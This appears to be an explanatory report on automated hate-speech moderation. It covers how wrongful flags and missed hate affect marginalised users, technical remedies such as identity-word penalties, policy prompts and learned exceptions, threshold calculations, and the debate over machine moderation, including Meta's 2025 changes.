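Some people change their spelling to get past the software. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) cites a Washington Post article on this kind of code, called "algospeak". One example is "le dollar bean", which comes from how TikTok's automated voice read "le$bian", a spelling meant to get past the app's filter. Screen readers may also misread coded words to the people who use them.

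Black activists on Facebook have used slang, emojis and hashtags to avoid moderation, according to press reports that Haimson and colleagues cite. Some also keep back-up accounts and tell one another which posts led to a suspension. Coded language doesn't always work. One of the survey's participants believed that Facebook also removed criticism of "yt people", a respelling of "white people". Abusers disguise their words too, so developers have good reason to teach a classifier new spellings, but this also catches harmless people who use them.

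Coded spelling also makes identity tagging less useful. If the people who expect to be wrongly flagged are the ones who write "le$bian", a tagger may miss many of the comments an audit most needs to check.

Others say less about themselves. Heung and colleagues found that some disabled creators limit how they disclose their disability. According to a summary of *Nothing Micro About It*, an earlier study of disabled social media users, some participants hid their disability, stopped posting photos of themselves, or deliberately made posts that were unlikely to go viral. *ctrl+alt+lgbt* (2026), an American poll by the non-profit LGBT Tech, reports that "meaningful shares" of respondents had experienced takedowns, reduced visibility, account penalties and self-censorship, but its announcement gives no percentages for these. Around three in four respondents worried about censorship, restrictions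 on content or losing LGBTQ spaces online, though these worries are weaker evidence than reported experiences.

The potential losses are clearer. In the same poll, 65 per cent said online spaces had affected how they discovered or learned about their LGBTQ identity. Ninety per cent of transgender respondents said the internet was important for finding LGBTQ-friendly healthcare. Someone who avoids the words "trans" or "lesbian" to escape a filter also becomes harder to find for readers searching for those words.

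Some people leave the platform. A participant in Haimson and colleagues' survey moved to another one after Facebook removed her post about racism. Hartmann and colleagues, summarising Heung's work on disabled creators, say wrongful removal can lead to self-censorship and disengagement. Surveys probably undercount people who quit. Heung and colleagues recruited creators who had public accounts and posted several times a year, which excluded anyone who had already stopped posting.

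None of these studies followed people before and after a removal, so they can't separate its effect from other reasons for posting less. A forum could estimate that effect from its own records. If it holds comments that score above 0.8, it could have people pick out harmless comments that scored 0.81 or 0.79, then count how often each group of authors posted over the next three months. The two sets of comments would be nearly alike, apart from the flag. If the flagged authors posted noticeably less, the flag would be the most likely reason.

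### Missed hate silences the same people

People who write about their identity also suffer when moderation misses hate. The disabled creators in Heung and colleagues' study complained of wrongful censorship, and also found that platforms took no action on ableist hate (abuse targeting disability) they reported. LGBTQ creators in the study received significantly more of this abuse than the others. In LGBT Tech's poll, 72 per cent of respondents had experienced anti-LGBTQ harassment online.

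Abuse that stays online affects people's behaviour in much the same way as wrongful removal. *Why Content Moderation Must Account for Disability*, a Tech Policy Press commentary, describes disabled people who block and report abuse by hand, ask others to report it, or reply to educate the abuser, and says that many end up censoring themselves. Amnesty International interviewed LGBTI people in Hungary about Facebook and found that they increasingly censored themselves or withdrew. Many felt unable to leave because the site reaches more than half the population and they needed it for work, friends and civic life. Interviewees kept seeing hostile posts even after blocking accounts, reporting content and telling Facebook they were not interested. Amnesty's *A Thousand Cuts*, an investigation of X in Poland, concludes that abuse there has contributed to LGBTI people's fear of being themselves,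 online and offline.

The campaign groups GLAAD, UltraViolet and All Out surveyed more than 7,000 Meta users in 86 countries in 2025, after the company had loosened its hate speech rules. Seventy-seven per cent felt less safe expressing themselves freely. Most respondents were women or LGBTQ people and campaigners ran the survey, so the figure does not represent Meta's users in general. The new rules also permit some of the hate that respondents objected to, such as calling LGBTQ people mentally ill, so a more accurate classifier would not remove it.

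The same person can be harmed by both missed abuse and wrongful removal. The author of the Arabic post told the Oversight Board that as the account grew, homophobic trolls increasingly targeted it with abusive comments and mass reports. The abuse remained a problem, while the reports helped get a harmless post removed. Luther, Heuer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Take the Power Back* that automated moderation makes both errors with the same marginalised groups, adding to the harm they already face. The researchers asked 40 German activists who had been targets of hate speech what kind of filter they wanted for their own Instagram accounts. On every part of the app, the activists valued being able to oversee the filter and reverse its decisions.

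This makes survey answers about self-censorship hard to interpret. Someone who stops writing "as a gay man" may fear being flagged, hateful replies, or both, and the remedies for the two conflict. Suppose that in the imaginary forum from the start, where 10 of 100 comments are hateful, all the hate is about gay people and the harmless comments naming a group come from gay members writing about themselves. Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 would spare them three more hateful comments but flag at least four more of their own harmless ones.

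## Can wrong flags be reduced without letting more hate through?

Wrong flags can be reduced to some extent without letting more hate through. Raising the threshold for flagging a post isn't enough, because it reduces wrong flags but misses more hate. A forum needs a classifier that is better at telling hateful posts from harmless ones, or human reviewers who are. Adding harmless examples to the training data, as Jigsaw did in 2018, barely reduced accuracy but left most of the bias in place. Researchers have since tried several other remedies.

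### Making identity words count for less

Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, kept the same training examples but changed what the model learned from them. They trained BERT on posts from the social network Gab, and separately on sentences from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. They also listed 25 identity words, including "muslim", "gay" and "black", that a simpler model had relied on heavily.

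During training, they hid each of these words in turn and measured how much the hate score changed, averaging over many different neighbouring words. This gave the importance of the word on its own. They then trained the model to make this total as small as possible:

total = ordinary training error + α × sum over identity words of (importance of the word)²

The number α sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty applies only to a word's average effect, so a model can lower the total by ignoring the word "gay" by itself and still react to "gay" next to "disgusting".

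The team tested the result on 1,586 Gab posts and on 12,500 New York Times articles containing the listed words. They assumed the articles were free of hate except in quotations. They also tried deleting the 25 words.

| Model trained on Gab | News articles wrongly flagged | Recall on Gab | Precision on Gab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 22% | 67% | 70% |
| Identity words deleted | 10% | 60% | 68% |
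| Weak penalty (α = 0.1) | 17% | 69% | 70% |
| Strong penalty (α = 1) | 10% | 69% | 64% |

Deleting the words halved the wrong flags on news, but the program missed more hate, since it will fail to detect some attacks on Jews without the word "Jews". The strong penalty reduced wrong flags on news by as much without losing recall, but its lower precision implies that it wrongly flagged about 143 of the 1,214 harmless Gab posts, up from about 107. The weak penalty was the better compromise, with a quarter fewer wrong flags on news and almost no change on Gab.

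The university's announcement, *Context Reduces Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection Algorithms* (Dawson, 2020), reports only that accuracy on the news articles rose from 77 to 90 per cent. The articles contained no hate, so a program that never flagged anything would have scored 100 per cent.

Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, reran the experiments and confirmed only some of the results. On Gab, the weak penalty reduced wrong flags on news from 30 to 25 per cent and raised recall. On Stormfront, the strong penalty raised wrong flags from 8 to 9 per cent and lowered recall from 58 to 52 per cent. Kennedy and colleagues had reported fewer wrong flags and no change in recall. Repeated runs of the same model differed by several points, so some of these differences may be chance.

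The method roughly quadruples training time but adds no computation once the classifier is in use. Like Jigsaw's remedy, it helps only the groups whose names are on the list.

### Giving the model a policy to read

A forum can also write down its rules, have a language model apply them, and change them by editing the text. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model that receives an instruction, the policy and the post, and returns a verdict with a probability. Some systems, such as the one in *Classification is a RAG problem* (2025), look up an expert-written policy with explanations and difficult examples.

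*CoPE* (2025) presents a small model that reached an F1 of 91 per cent on hate speech, compared with 87 per cent for GPT-4o. The small model's precision was 89 per cent and its recall was 93 per cent, but its precision would be far lower on a forum where hate is rare.

A written definition does not always change what the model does. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, a definition that lists sex as a protected characteristic did not close the gap for women. Hy4 still missed 27 hateful sentences about women, and it explained 20 of them as personal dislike or as aimed at an individual. DeepSeek did not classify a threat to murder "that woman" as targeting her as a member of a protected group, but it classified the same threat as hate speech for all six other groups.

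Leaving a group out of the definition had a clearer effect. Hy4 missed 13 attacks on immigrants that it had caught without the definition.

Extra instructions can also make a model more lenient towards abuse as well as reclaimed language. Chance and Chang added a sentence to the policy of ShieldGemma, a Google moderation model, saying that reclaimed language is allowed. The model's average probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed slurs, as intended, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. The model recognised more reclaimed uses, but at the same threshold it would also miss more abuse. Definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use helped Google's general model Gemma 2, but most of the verdicts they changed in Llama 3 became wrong.

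Instructions about quotation have worked better. With them, as described earlier, GPT-4 wrongly flagged far less counterspeech and missed only slightly more hate.

### Learning the exceptions from mistakes

Badhe and Tiwari (2026), in *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough*, argue that official policies are too general to settle recurring hard cases. Their method, LEDGER, leaves the policy alone and adds a short list of rules learned from the model's own errors:

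1. The model applies the policy to between 240 and 480 posts that people have labelled.
2. A second model studies the errors and writes rules. In each section of the policy, exceptions come before violations, and every rule states when it does not apply.
3. The first model judges the posts again and cites the rule behind each verdict.
4. The program counts how many errors each rule fixed and how many correct verdicts it spoiled. It keeps the reliable rules, rewrites the harmful ones and deletes those that the model never used.

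The fourth step matters because a rule written to fix one error can easily cause others. An exception for posts that quote a slur would rescue counterspeech, but it would also excuse people who quote abuse with approval, unless the rule excludes them. The overall effect is:

change in accuracy = (errors fixed − correct verdicts spoiled) / number of posts

If the policy alone gets 300 of 400 posts right, and the rules fix 40 errors but reverse 12 correct verdicts, accuracy rises by 28/400, or 7 percentage points.

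Badhe and Tiwari tested the method on HateXplain, the social media posts in SBIC, and a collection of unfair contract terms. The average F1 across labels rose by 4.2 to 11.1 points, and the rate of wrong flags on posts about particular groups fell by up to 24.1 points. Missed hate also lowers F1, so the rules did more than make the model lenient. They also worked on models that were not used to learn them.

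The main measure of wrong flags includes offensive posts that the model called hate speech, so not all of the reduction was in harmless posts. The rules also copy the majority view of the labellers, who often disagreed about posts in HateXplain. Even so, a medium-sized forum can label the few hundred posts required, and moderators can read and correct every rule.

### Knowing who is speaking

None of these remedies shows the model whether the person using a slur belongs to the group it targets. MultiPRIDE, a 2026 contest, tested whether information about the author helps. Its organisers, Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, collected 4,983 posts in Italian, Spanish and English that contained slurs or other terms for LGBTQ people (*MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026*). Five people judged whether the author of each post was using the term in a reclaimed way. For the Italian and Spanish posts, teams could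 also use the author's profile biography.

Adding biographies lowered average F1 in 15 of 24 comparisons between a team's results with and without them, and raised it in nine. The largest gain was about 0.03 and the largest loss about 0.15. One team blamed irrelevant biographies, such as "Music lover" or "Madrid".

The best systems that read only the post scored 0.90 in Italian but 0.64 in English. Some of the Italian success came from words that nearly always had the same label. In the test posts, "trans" was not reclaimed in 451 of 456 cases, while some forms of one slur were always reclaimed. Systems can score well on such a collection by learning which label goes with each word, which is also how classifiers come to flag the word "gay".

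Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, tried to use the author's identity more directly. They had a language model guess from each post and biography whether the author seemed to belong to or support the LGBTQ community, trained a second model to reproduce those guesses, and combined that second model with a classifier for reclaimed slurs. The combined system scored 0.88 in Italian and 0.64 in Spanish, against 0.90 and 0.67 for the ordinary one, but neither difference was statistically significant.

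The method would carry serious privacy risks even if it worked. A forum would have to guess its members' sexuality, and in Italian the second model disagreed with about a quarter of the first model's unverified guesses. A leak could reveal gay members' sexuality to their families or employers, or lead to prosecution in countries that punish homosexuality. Tedeschini and Fasulo say they do not endorse using their model to identify or expose anyone. Abusers could also get more lenient treatment by adding a rainbow flag to their profiles. Members of a group often disagree about reclaimed slurs even when they know that the author is one of them.

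The conversation is a safer source of context because everyone on the forum can already read it. *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content* recommends giving it to classifiers and the people who label their training data, though more context takes longer to read and labellers may interpret it differently. It also suggests asking users about their purpose before they post. Someone who quotes an insult could tick a box to say they are criticising it. Abusers could tick the box too, so a forum should treat the answer as a reason for a person to review the post, not to let it through.

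### Where to set the threshold

However good the classifier, a forum still has to decide when to act on its scores. Let *p* be the probability that a post is hateful, *F* the cost of a false positive, and *M* the cost of a miss (a false negative). Removing the post does harm only if it is harmless, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *F*. Leaving it up does harm only if it is hateful, so the expected cost is *p* × *M*. The forum should remove the post when:

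(1 − *p*) × *F* < *p* × *M*

Rearranging this gives the threshold:

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a wrong removal is four times as bad as a miss, the threshold for removal is a 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8 probability that a post is hateful. Of five posts with that probability, on average four are hateful and one is harmless. Removing all five causes one wrong removal, and leaving them all up causes four misses, which is equally bad. Above 0.8, removing posts does less harm than leaving them up.

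The threshold for sending a post to a moderator is much lower, because a wrong flag wastes only a little time. Suppose each review has a loss of 1 and each miss has a loss of 50. *F* is then 1, and *M* is 50 − 1 = 49, because catching the hateful post would also have required a review. The threshold is 1 / (1 + 49) = 0.02.

Having moderators also raises the threshold for automatic removal. The threshold of 0.8 suits a forum that has nobody to check posts. On the same scale, a wrong removal counts as a loss of 200 units. When moderators are available, removing a post without review saves 1 unit but adds an expected loss of 200 × (1 − *p*), so it is worthwhile only when *p* is above 0.995.

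These figures assume that moderators are always right. If they misjudge one post in ten, review is worthwhile only for posts with a probability of being hateful above about 0.32. Below that, wrong removals do more harm than correct ones prevent. Requiring a second moderator to agree before any removal lowers the threshold to about 0.07, provided that the two make mistakes independently.

The rule also fails if the scores are not true probabilities. A score of 0.85 should mean that 85 per cent of the posts with that score are hateful, but Perspective's scores do not mean this. A language model's probabilities may not either, since they measure how strongly the model favours one answer over the other. Suppose that 200 comments on a forum score 0.85 but only 60 are hateful. A forum that trusts the score and uses the threshold of 0.8 removes them all, including 140 that are not hateful, which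 does 140 × 4 = 560 units of harm. Leaving them all up would have done 60 units, one for each hateful comment.

The remedy is calibration, in which moderators label a sample of posts at each score level and the forum replaces the score with the share they found hateful. In this example, that turns 0.85 into 0.30. The forum needs to repeat this when its posts change, and to do it separately for each language. *KIT-TIP-NLP at MultiPRIDE* (HB, Ptaszynski and colleagues, 2026) found that the best threshold in the MultiPRIDE contest varied significantly between languages. The forum also needs to calibrate separately for comments about different groups, since a score of 0.85 may mean something different for comments that contain the word "gay".

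### Sending uncertain cases to people

Many forums would rather have moderators check only the posts the model is unsure about. This works if the model tends to be unsure when it is wrong. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, each model reported its confidence in each verdict. GLM was more confident in a correct verdict than in a wrong one about 93 per cent of the time, DeepSeek 90 per cent and MiniMax 78 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

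MiniMax was at least 90 per cent confident in 84 per cent of its errors, so moderators who checked only its less confident verdicts would miss those errors. Confidence did not help with hate against women either, because the models were about as confident in their errors about women as in those about other groups.

Disagreement between two models may be a better signal. Hy4 missed 30 of the hateful sentences about women in the shared test, and MiniMax missed only two, so a forum that ran both and checked every disagreement would have sent at least 28 of Hy4's misses to a moderator. Running two models takes more computation and does not reveal the errors they share. All four models shared 26 errors, nearly ten times as many as expected if their errors were unrelated.

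### Filters that users control themselves

A personal filter hides comments from one reader and leaves them up for everyone else, so a wrong flag does much less harm, especially if the reader can uncover the comment with a click. For a reader who finds seeing a hateful comment four times as bad as a needless click, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2. Another reader who enjoys jokes with reclaimed slurs can choose a much higher threshold or turn the filter off.

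The activists in the Instagram study by Luther and colleagues wanted this kind of control. The researchers surveyed them three times and showed them the group's earlier ratings so that they could reconsider their own. For comments, the activists most wanted to choose whether the filter removes detected hate, blurs it, puts it behind a warning or saves it for later. Filtering by chosen words came second, and being able to change the filter's decisions came third. For the home feed, they most wanted a filter that distinguishes hate from counterspeech, which many classifiers do badly. The researchers told participants not to worry about what was technically possible, so the study shows what people want from a filter but not how many errors one would make.

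*What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* (Rashed and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) presents a working filter, a browser extension called DIY-MOD. Users describe in their own words what they want to avoid, and the extension blurs or rewrites that part of a post, or alters an image, and marks the change. In two studies, participants felt safer and more in control. The extension was designed for many kinds of distress, such as phobias and trauma, so the studies provide little evidence about its accuracy on hate speech.

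Personal filters require the people they protect to set them up, and they may hide threats that those people need to see. The hate also stays visible to everyone without a filter.

### Which remedies help with both errors

Human review and learned exceptions seem most likely to reduce both wrong flags and missed hate speech. Raising the threshold, deleting identity words and telling a model to be lenient mostly reduce one error by increasing the other.

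| Remedy | Wrong flags | Missed hate | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold | Fewer | More | None |
| Deleting identity words | Fewer | More | None |
| Weak penalty on identity words | Somewhat fewer | About the same | Longer training and a word list |
| Definition in the prompt | Depends on the model | Depends on the model; the gap for women remains | Testing each model |
| Exceptions learned from errors | Fewer | Probably no more | A few hundred labelled posts |
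| Guessing the author's identity | No clear gain | No clear gain | Privacy |
| Review by moderators | Fewer | Fewer, if low-scoring posts are included | Staff time |
| Personal filters | Fewer posts removed for everyone | More hate visible to people without a filter | Work for the people under attack |

Without needing to know who its members are, a forum with little money could start by learning exceptions from its own mistakes and having two people agree on each removal.

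## What are the arguments for and against moderating hate speech by machine?

Learned exceptions and a second reviewer reduce errors but don't eliminate them, so a forum still has to decide whether software should judge hate speech at all. The arguments in favour mostly compare software with what would happen without it. Several of the arguments against would still apply even if the software were accurate.

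### Too much to read

The commonest argument for automation is about volume:

1. A large platform receives far more posts than people could ever read.
2. Some of those posts are hateful, and the platform ought to act on them.
3. Only software can look at every post.
4. Therefore the platform has to use software.

One argument for moderating by machine is that people post more than human moderators could review. *Governing Online Speech* (Douek, 2021), a law article, cites a figure of 500 hours of new video on YouTube every minute, or 720,000 hours a day. Watching each day's uploads once would take 90,000 people working eight hours each. Reading every public tweet and retweet from the day that Tonneau and colleagues studied, at 100 an hour, would take about 470,000 people working the same hours.

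Gillespie (2018), in *The Scale Is Just Unfathomable*, accepts that the volume of posts creates demand for automation, but not that it justifies automation. Deciding what is offensive is a value judgement that depends on context and on norms that people keep disputing. Gillespie thinks software should not make such decisions and perhaps cannot. The third premise is also too strong, because members can report posts and moderators can read those. Gillespie describes early forums where members knew the moderator and could debate hard cases together, which is still possible on a small site.

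But human moderation on a large platform rarely resembles that. By Gillespie's own account, hired reviewers may have only seconds for each complaint and usually see the post without its context. Leaving posts unread also does harm, as with the hateful tweets that stayed online for months. The volume argument therefore supports using software to choose what people read first, but supports letting it remove posts much less strongly. It hardly applies to a forum whose volunteers can read everything.

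### Hate that drives people out

Another argument for machine moderation is that it can protect free expression. Hate that stays up leads some of its targets to say less or leave, and Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach mention in *Algorithmic content moderation* that abuse can drive contributors away. Most of the damage happens when people see the post, so a forum has to find hate quickly, which usually means using software. Tonneau and colleagues cite research that links exposure to hate with poorer mental health and with attacks on refugees in Germany.

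In 2025, the members of Meta's Oversight Board disagreed about how far this reasoning goes when they ruled on two posts about migrants. One, from a Polish political party, contained a racist slur, and the other, from Germany, described immigrants as gang rapists. The majority wanted both removed and said that Meta could consider the cumulative effect of such posts. The minority would have allowed removal only if the posts were likely to incite imminent violence or discrimination, and pointed out that the posts called for nothing beyond voting and debate.

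Even someone who agrees with the majority that hate speech should be removed has a reason to hesitate over using software, because a classifier also removes harmless posts by the people it is supposed to keep on the forum. In surveys, disabled and LGBTQ users report losses from both hate speech and wrongful removals, but the results can't show which are larger.

### Sparing moderators and treating everyone alike

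York and McSherry, writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), consider relief for moderators the main benefit of automation. They add that the people who label examples to train the software have to look at similar material, though total exposure may still fall because each labelled example can be reused many times. However, if people still make the decisions, they see hateful posts more often in each hour of work. At 100 posts an hour and the rates Tonneau and colleagues measured, a moderator reading at random would meet a hateful post about every three and a half hours. With the sorted queue, it would be about every 13 minutes. A forum therefore can't claim the full benefit of sparing its moderators and also promise that a person reads every flagged post.

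The other benefit supporters often mention is consistency, which is an advantage if similar cases should be treated alike. Human reviewers reached different verdicts on the same Instagram post about Arabic insults, whereas a program usually gives the same text the same verdict each time. Just Security's *Is Generative AI the Answer for the Failures of Content Moderation?* quotes OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 labels content more consistently and needs less involvement from moderators.

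But a program that always gives the same sentence the same verdict may still treat groups differently. Some models change their verdict when only the group named in the sentence changes. A consistent program can also enforce a bad rule thoroughly. Gorwa and colleagues recall that Facebook once wrote rules meant to treat all racial categories equally, which left out subgroups such as "black children". Software that applied those rules perfectly would have left up all the attacks on black children that they allowed.

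### Judging the pattern of errors

Evelyn Douek's case for judging a system as a whole has three steps:

1. Anyone who enforces a rule over millions of posts will remove some harmless ones and miss some violations.
2. Avoiding one kind of error usually means accepting more of the other.
3. So a single mistake cannot show that a system is bad. People should ask which error rates are acceptable and which kind of error to prefer.

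Douek gives the example of Facebook's ban on advertisements for medical masks in March 2020. Facebook's software blocked volunteers who were sewing masks for hospitals, while some mask sellers' advertisements still got through. Journalists could find stories about both kinds of error wherever Facebook set its threshold. Similarly, one wrongly flagged statement of identity, such as "I am gay", shows that a classifier can make this mistake, but a forum needs to know how often it happens to decide whether to replace the classifier.

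Douek warns that companies could use the argument that errors are inevitable to excuse neglect. In August 2020 Facebook failed to remove a militia's event page that called on people to bring weapons to a protest in Kenosha, Wisconsin. Mark Zuckerberg called this an operational mistake, but people had reported the event 455 times, 66 per cent of all event reports that day, which made it look like a failure of the whole system. Douek says that accepting the inevitability of errors only starts the discussion, and that outsiders need data on the errors to continue it.

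Douek (2022), in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, went further, urging lawmakers to look beyond correcting individual mistakes to the design decisions that come before them. Klonick (2023), in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, replied that individual decisions are an essential part of the system, and that setting them against systemic reform could undo hard-won rights to transparency and appeal. The Arabic case supports Klonick, because one author's appeal revealed that Meta gave its Arabic-speaking moderators their internal guidance only in English.

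The system with the lower overall error rate may be less fair. Suppose a forum has 10,000 harmless posts, 500 of which mention being gay. System A wrongly removes 100 posts, spread evenly. System B wrongly removes 80, but 60 of them mention being gay, so it removes 12 per cent of the harmless posts that mention being gay and 0.2 per cent of the others. Douek's approach requires information about a system's biases, so it can account for this, but only if the platform counts errors for each group.

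### Permission before speaking

Emma Llansó, a free-expression advocate then at the Center for Democracy and Technology, argued in 2020 that better AI cannot solve the central problem with filtering posts before publication, which is that everyone needs approval to speak. A more accurate filter would wrongly block fewer posts, but people would still need its permission. Readers also never see what the filter blocks, so they cannot judge whether it was right. Lawyers call this kind of requirement a prior restraint, and free-speech law has long disfavored it when governments impose it.

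Douek agrees that most automated moderation happens at upload and therefore works as a prior restraint, but points out that a private platform differs from a state and that its sanctions are usually milder. A newspaper editor also chooses letters before printing them. This reply is weaker when a government is behind the filter, and Gorwa and colleagues argue that some governments set removal deadlines so short that platforms in effect have to automate.

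Waiting until a post is published to moderate it would sometimes be hard to defend. After a terrorist broadcast the murders at a mosque in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019, people tried to upload copies of the video to Facebook at least 1.5 million times in 24 hours. Facebook blocked about 1.2 million of them at upload by comparing each upload with digital fingerprints of copies it had already identified. A hate-speech classifier must predict whether a new sentence is hateful, which is much harder, so the success of matching is little evidence for blocking posts by prediction.

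Llansó's objection also depends on what the software does. Coral's early warning left commenters free to post their comments unchanged, whereas Twitch's AutoMod holds a message until someone approves it. A forum can avoid the objection by publishing first and reviewing afterwards, but any hate speech stays visible until a moderator reviews it.

### Political choices that look technical

What counts as hate speech is a political question, and developers answer part of it when they choose training labels and thresholds. According to Gorwa and colleagues, the better such software works, the less people notice that anyone made a choice, as has happened with spam filters. Their example is Facebook's claim to remove 99.6 per cent of terrorist propaganda proactively. The figure covered only the Islamic State group and al-Qaeda, so it left aside the dispute over who counts as a terrorist.

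Elkin-Koren and Perel (2023) are similarly concerned that AI moderation interferes with how societies work out norms of speech through public debate. They propose systems whose decisions can be disputed, with separate bodies for separate functions, as in government, and algorithms that contest one another's decisions. Researchers who build filters also recognise that choosing what to filter is political. *Safety and Fairness for Content Moderation in Generative Models* (Hao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), a Google paper about image generators, calls it "a normative governance decision".

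The politics of human moderation have been hidden too. Gorwa and colleagues describe it as famously secretive long before the recent push to automate. Software could be easier to examine, because a forum can publish the instructions it gives a language model and outsiders can run identity-swap tests on the model, which they can't do with a contractor's private judgement. This is a good defence of automation on forums that let people see and test their systems, but most large platforms don't.

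### Errors that fall on the people the rule protects

Forums justify hate-speech rules partly as protection for groups such as gay, Black and disabled people. If the software flags harmless posts by members of these groups more often than other people's, enforcement burdens the people the rules are meant to protect. In a 2025 joint declaration that York and McSherry quote, free-expression officials from the United Nations and three regional organisations warned that AI moderation can lead to "over-removal, discrimination and censorship".

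Supporters can reply that missed hate speech harms the same groups whose harmless posts the tool removes. If a tool removes nine attacks on gay people for every harmless post it removes by a gay member, many gay members might accept that trade-off. But the member who loses a post may not be the one spared an insult, and the forum has usually not asked either of them.

Newer language models are less likely to mistake plain statements of identity for hate speech, but they have improved much less on reclaimed slurs. Gorwa and colleagues argue that even a perfectly accurate classifier would affect groups unequally, because it has to adopt one definition of offence. In *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*, the Oversight Board advises continued testing of how automated systems affect the users most at risk. Such tests can reveal unequal errors, but people still have to choose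 the definition of offence.

### Does it matter that the tool only supports moderators?

Developers can answer many of these objections by saying that their tool doesn't decide anything:

1. The software only flags posts, and a person makes each decision.
2. A person who disagrees with a flag will overrule it.
3. So a wrong flag costs a little staff time, and the author loses nothing.

The first premise depends on having enough people to read the flags. Tonneau and colleagues estimate that Twitter did not have enough in Arabic, Spanish or Portuguese. A short-staffed forum may hold flagged posts until someone is free, so that in practice the flag alone removes them, or it may let software act alone on the highest scores. Facebook kept specialist reviewers for most suspected terrorist posts but removed some automatically when the tool's confidence was very high. The software also determines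 which posts moderators never see, including many of the hateful ones.

The second premise assumes that reviewers have the time, information and confidence to overrule the software. Gorwa and colleagues say that moderators usually lack the context to tell whether the writer belongs to the group in question, and Gillespie says that employers often judge moderators on speed as well as accuracy. The Snapchat moderators mostly resisted wrong explanations, but they were professionals in a short experiment.

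Reviewers can do a lot of damage by deferring to the software even a little. Suppose software flags 1,000 posts, of which 100 are hateful, and a reviewer who reads carefully is right 90 per cent of the time. The second column shows the results if the reviewer accepts three flags in ten without checking them.

| | Reads every post | Accepts 30% of flags without thought |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts removed | 90 | 93 |
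| Harmless posts removed | 90 | 333 |
| Share of removals that are wrong | 50% | 78% |

The careless reviewer catches three more hateful posts and wrongly removes 243 more harmless ones. A forum can check whether flags are swaying its reviewers by taking posts that several moderators have already judged harmless and adding them to the queue, some flagged and some not. If reviewers remove more of the flagged ones, the software is influencing decisions that the forum describes as human.

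The defence is sound when posts stay up until a person decides, staff clear the queue promptly, and a test like this finds little deference to the software. If any of these conditions fails, the forum has to justify using the software to make decisions.

### Tagging for study and tagging for enforcement

A researcher who tags comments usually wants a total, while a moderator has to judge each comment. Suppose software marks 1,000 comments as attacks on Muslims, and a hand-checked sample shows that a fifth of the marks are wrong. The researcher can report about 800 attacks, plus an estimate of those the software missed, without knowing which marks were wrong. A forum that removed all 1,000 comments has wrongly removed about 200, and would have to read all 1,000 to find out which.

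Research can tolerate more errors than enforcement, provided that the researcher measures them. It still needs a justification, because tags can leak and unequal errors can distort comparisons between groups. Enforcement has to meet those concerns and also give authors a reason for the decision and a way to appeal. Hao and colleagues used identity labels only for measurement. To check an image system for bias, they examined whether the rates of hateful, sexual and violent images varied with the apparent gender of the people shown, and they did not use the labels to decide which images to block.

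One problem is that a tool's purpose can change. Facebook, Google, Twitter and Microsoft share a database of fingerprints of terrorist material. The companies first said they would not automatically remove content that matched it. After the Christchurch attack, Facebook used the database to block hundreds of thousands of uploads automatically. Gorwa and colleagues note that outsiders had little way of seeing how the companies used the database, though it was never a research tool and blocking a murderer's video is easy to defend.

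The same change would be much harder to defend for an identity tagger. Carvallo and colleagues' software mistakenly tagged "Black" in a comment praising an exhibition. The mistake was a useful example in an exploratory study, but a removal system would have deleted the reader's comment. A busy forum might still be tempted to reuse the tags, because they already exist and connecting them to its moderation queue would cost almost nothing.

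A forum that wants to use a research tool for enforcement should run new tests on its own posts, choose a threshold for the new purpose, and notify members. It can also apply Elkin-Koren and Perel's idea of separating functions, so that the people who tag comments for study give moderators totals for each group but not the tags on individual comments.

### Meta's case for less automation

Meta is one of the largest users of automated moderation, but in January 2025 the company's Joel Kaplan said that automated scanning for every kind of violation had caused too many mistakes and too much censorship. Meta would therefore focus its scanning on illegal and severe material, such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud, and rely more on user reports for lesser violations.

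Meta also loosened its rules, dropping its restrictions on calling gay people mentally ill and on calling women household objects, according to BusinessWorld's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul*. Zuckerberg and Kaplan argued that people should be able to say on Meta's platforms what they can say on television or in Congress. FIRE, an American free-speech group, called the simpler rules promising and thought less automated flagging would improve them.

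Meta's complaint about mistakes supports only the change to scanning, because a company whose software misapplies its rules can use less software and keep the rules. EFF objected that Meta was applying its new standard selectively, particularly to allow more anti-LGBTQ speech, and argued that sincere reform could protect both free expression and marginalised users.

Other critics questioned the change to scanning itself. BusinessWorld reported that Meta gave no error rates or examples of overreach. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025) estimated that enforcement could stop in 97 per cent of key areas, including hate speech. Relying on reports also gives more work to the people under attack, who must read the abuse before reporting it. Tech Policy Press' *How Meta Turned Its Back on Human Rights* argues that the change breaks the company's public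 commitment to respect human rights.

In April 2025 the Oversight Board's *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* criticised Meta for hastily announcing changes to its moderation, and asked it to study whether less automated detection would have uneven effects around the world, especially in countries in crisis. The Board also announced that Meta had wrongly removed a drag artist's video over a term the artist used self-referentially, and had failed to remove a dehumanising comment about people with Down's syndrome. Less automated detection might prevent some wrongful removals, but would probably leave more dehumanising comments up.

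Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) states that enforcement mistakes in the United States halved, while violating content remained about as rare as before in most categories. SMEX, a digital-rights group based in Lebanon, replied that the figures are misleading because Meta's changes affected how it assesses and reports violations such as hate speech. A post that Meta now allows no longer counts as a violation, however many people see it.

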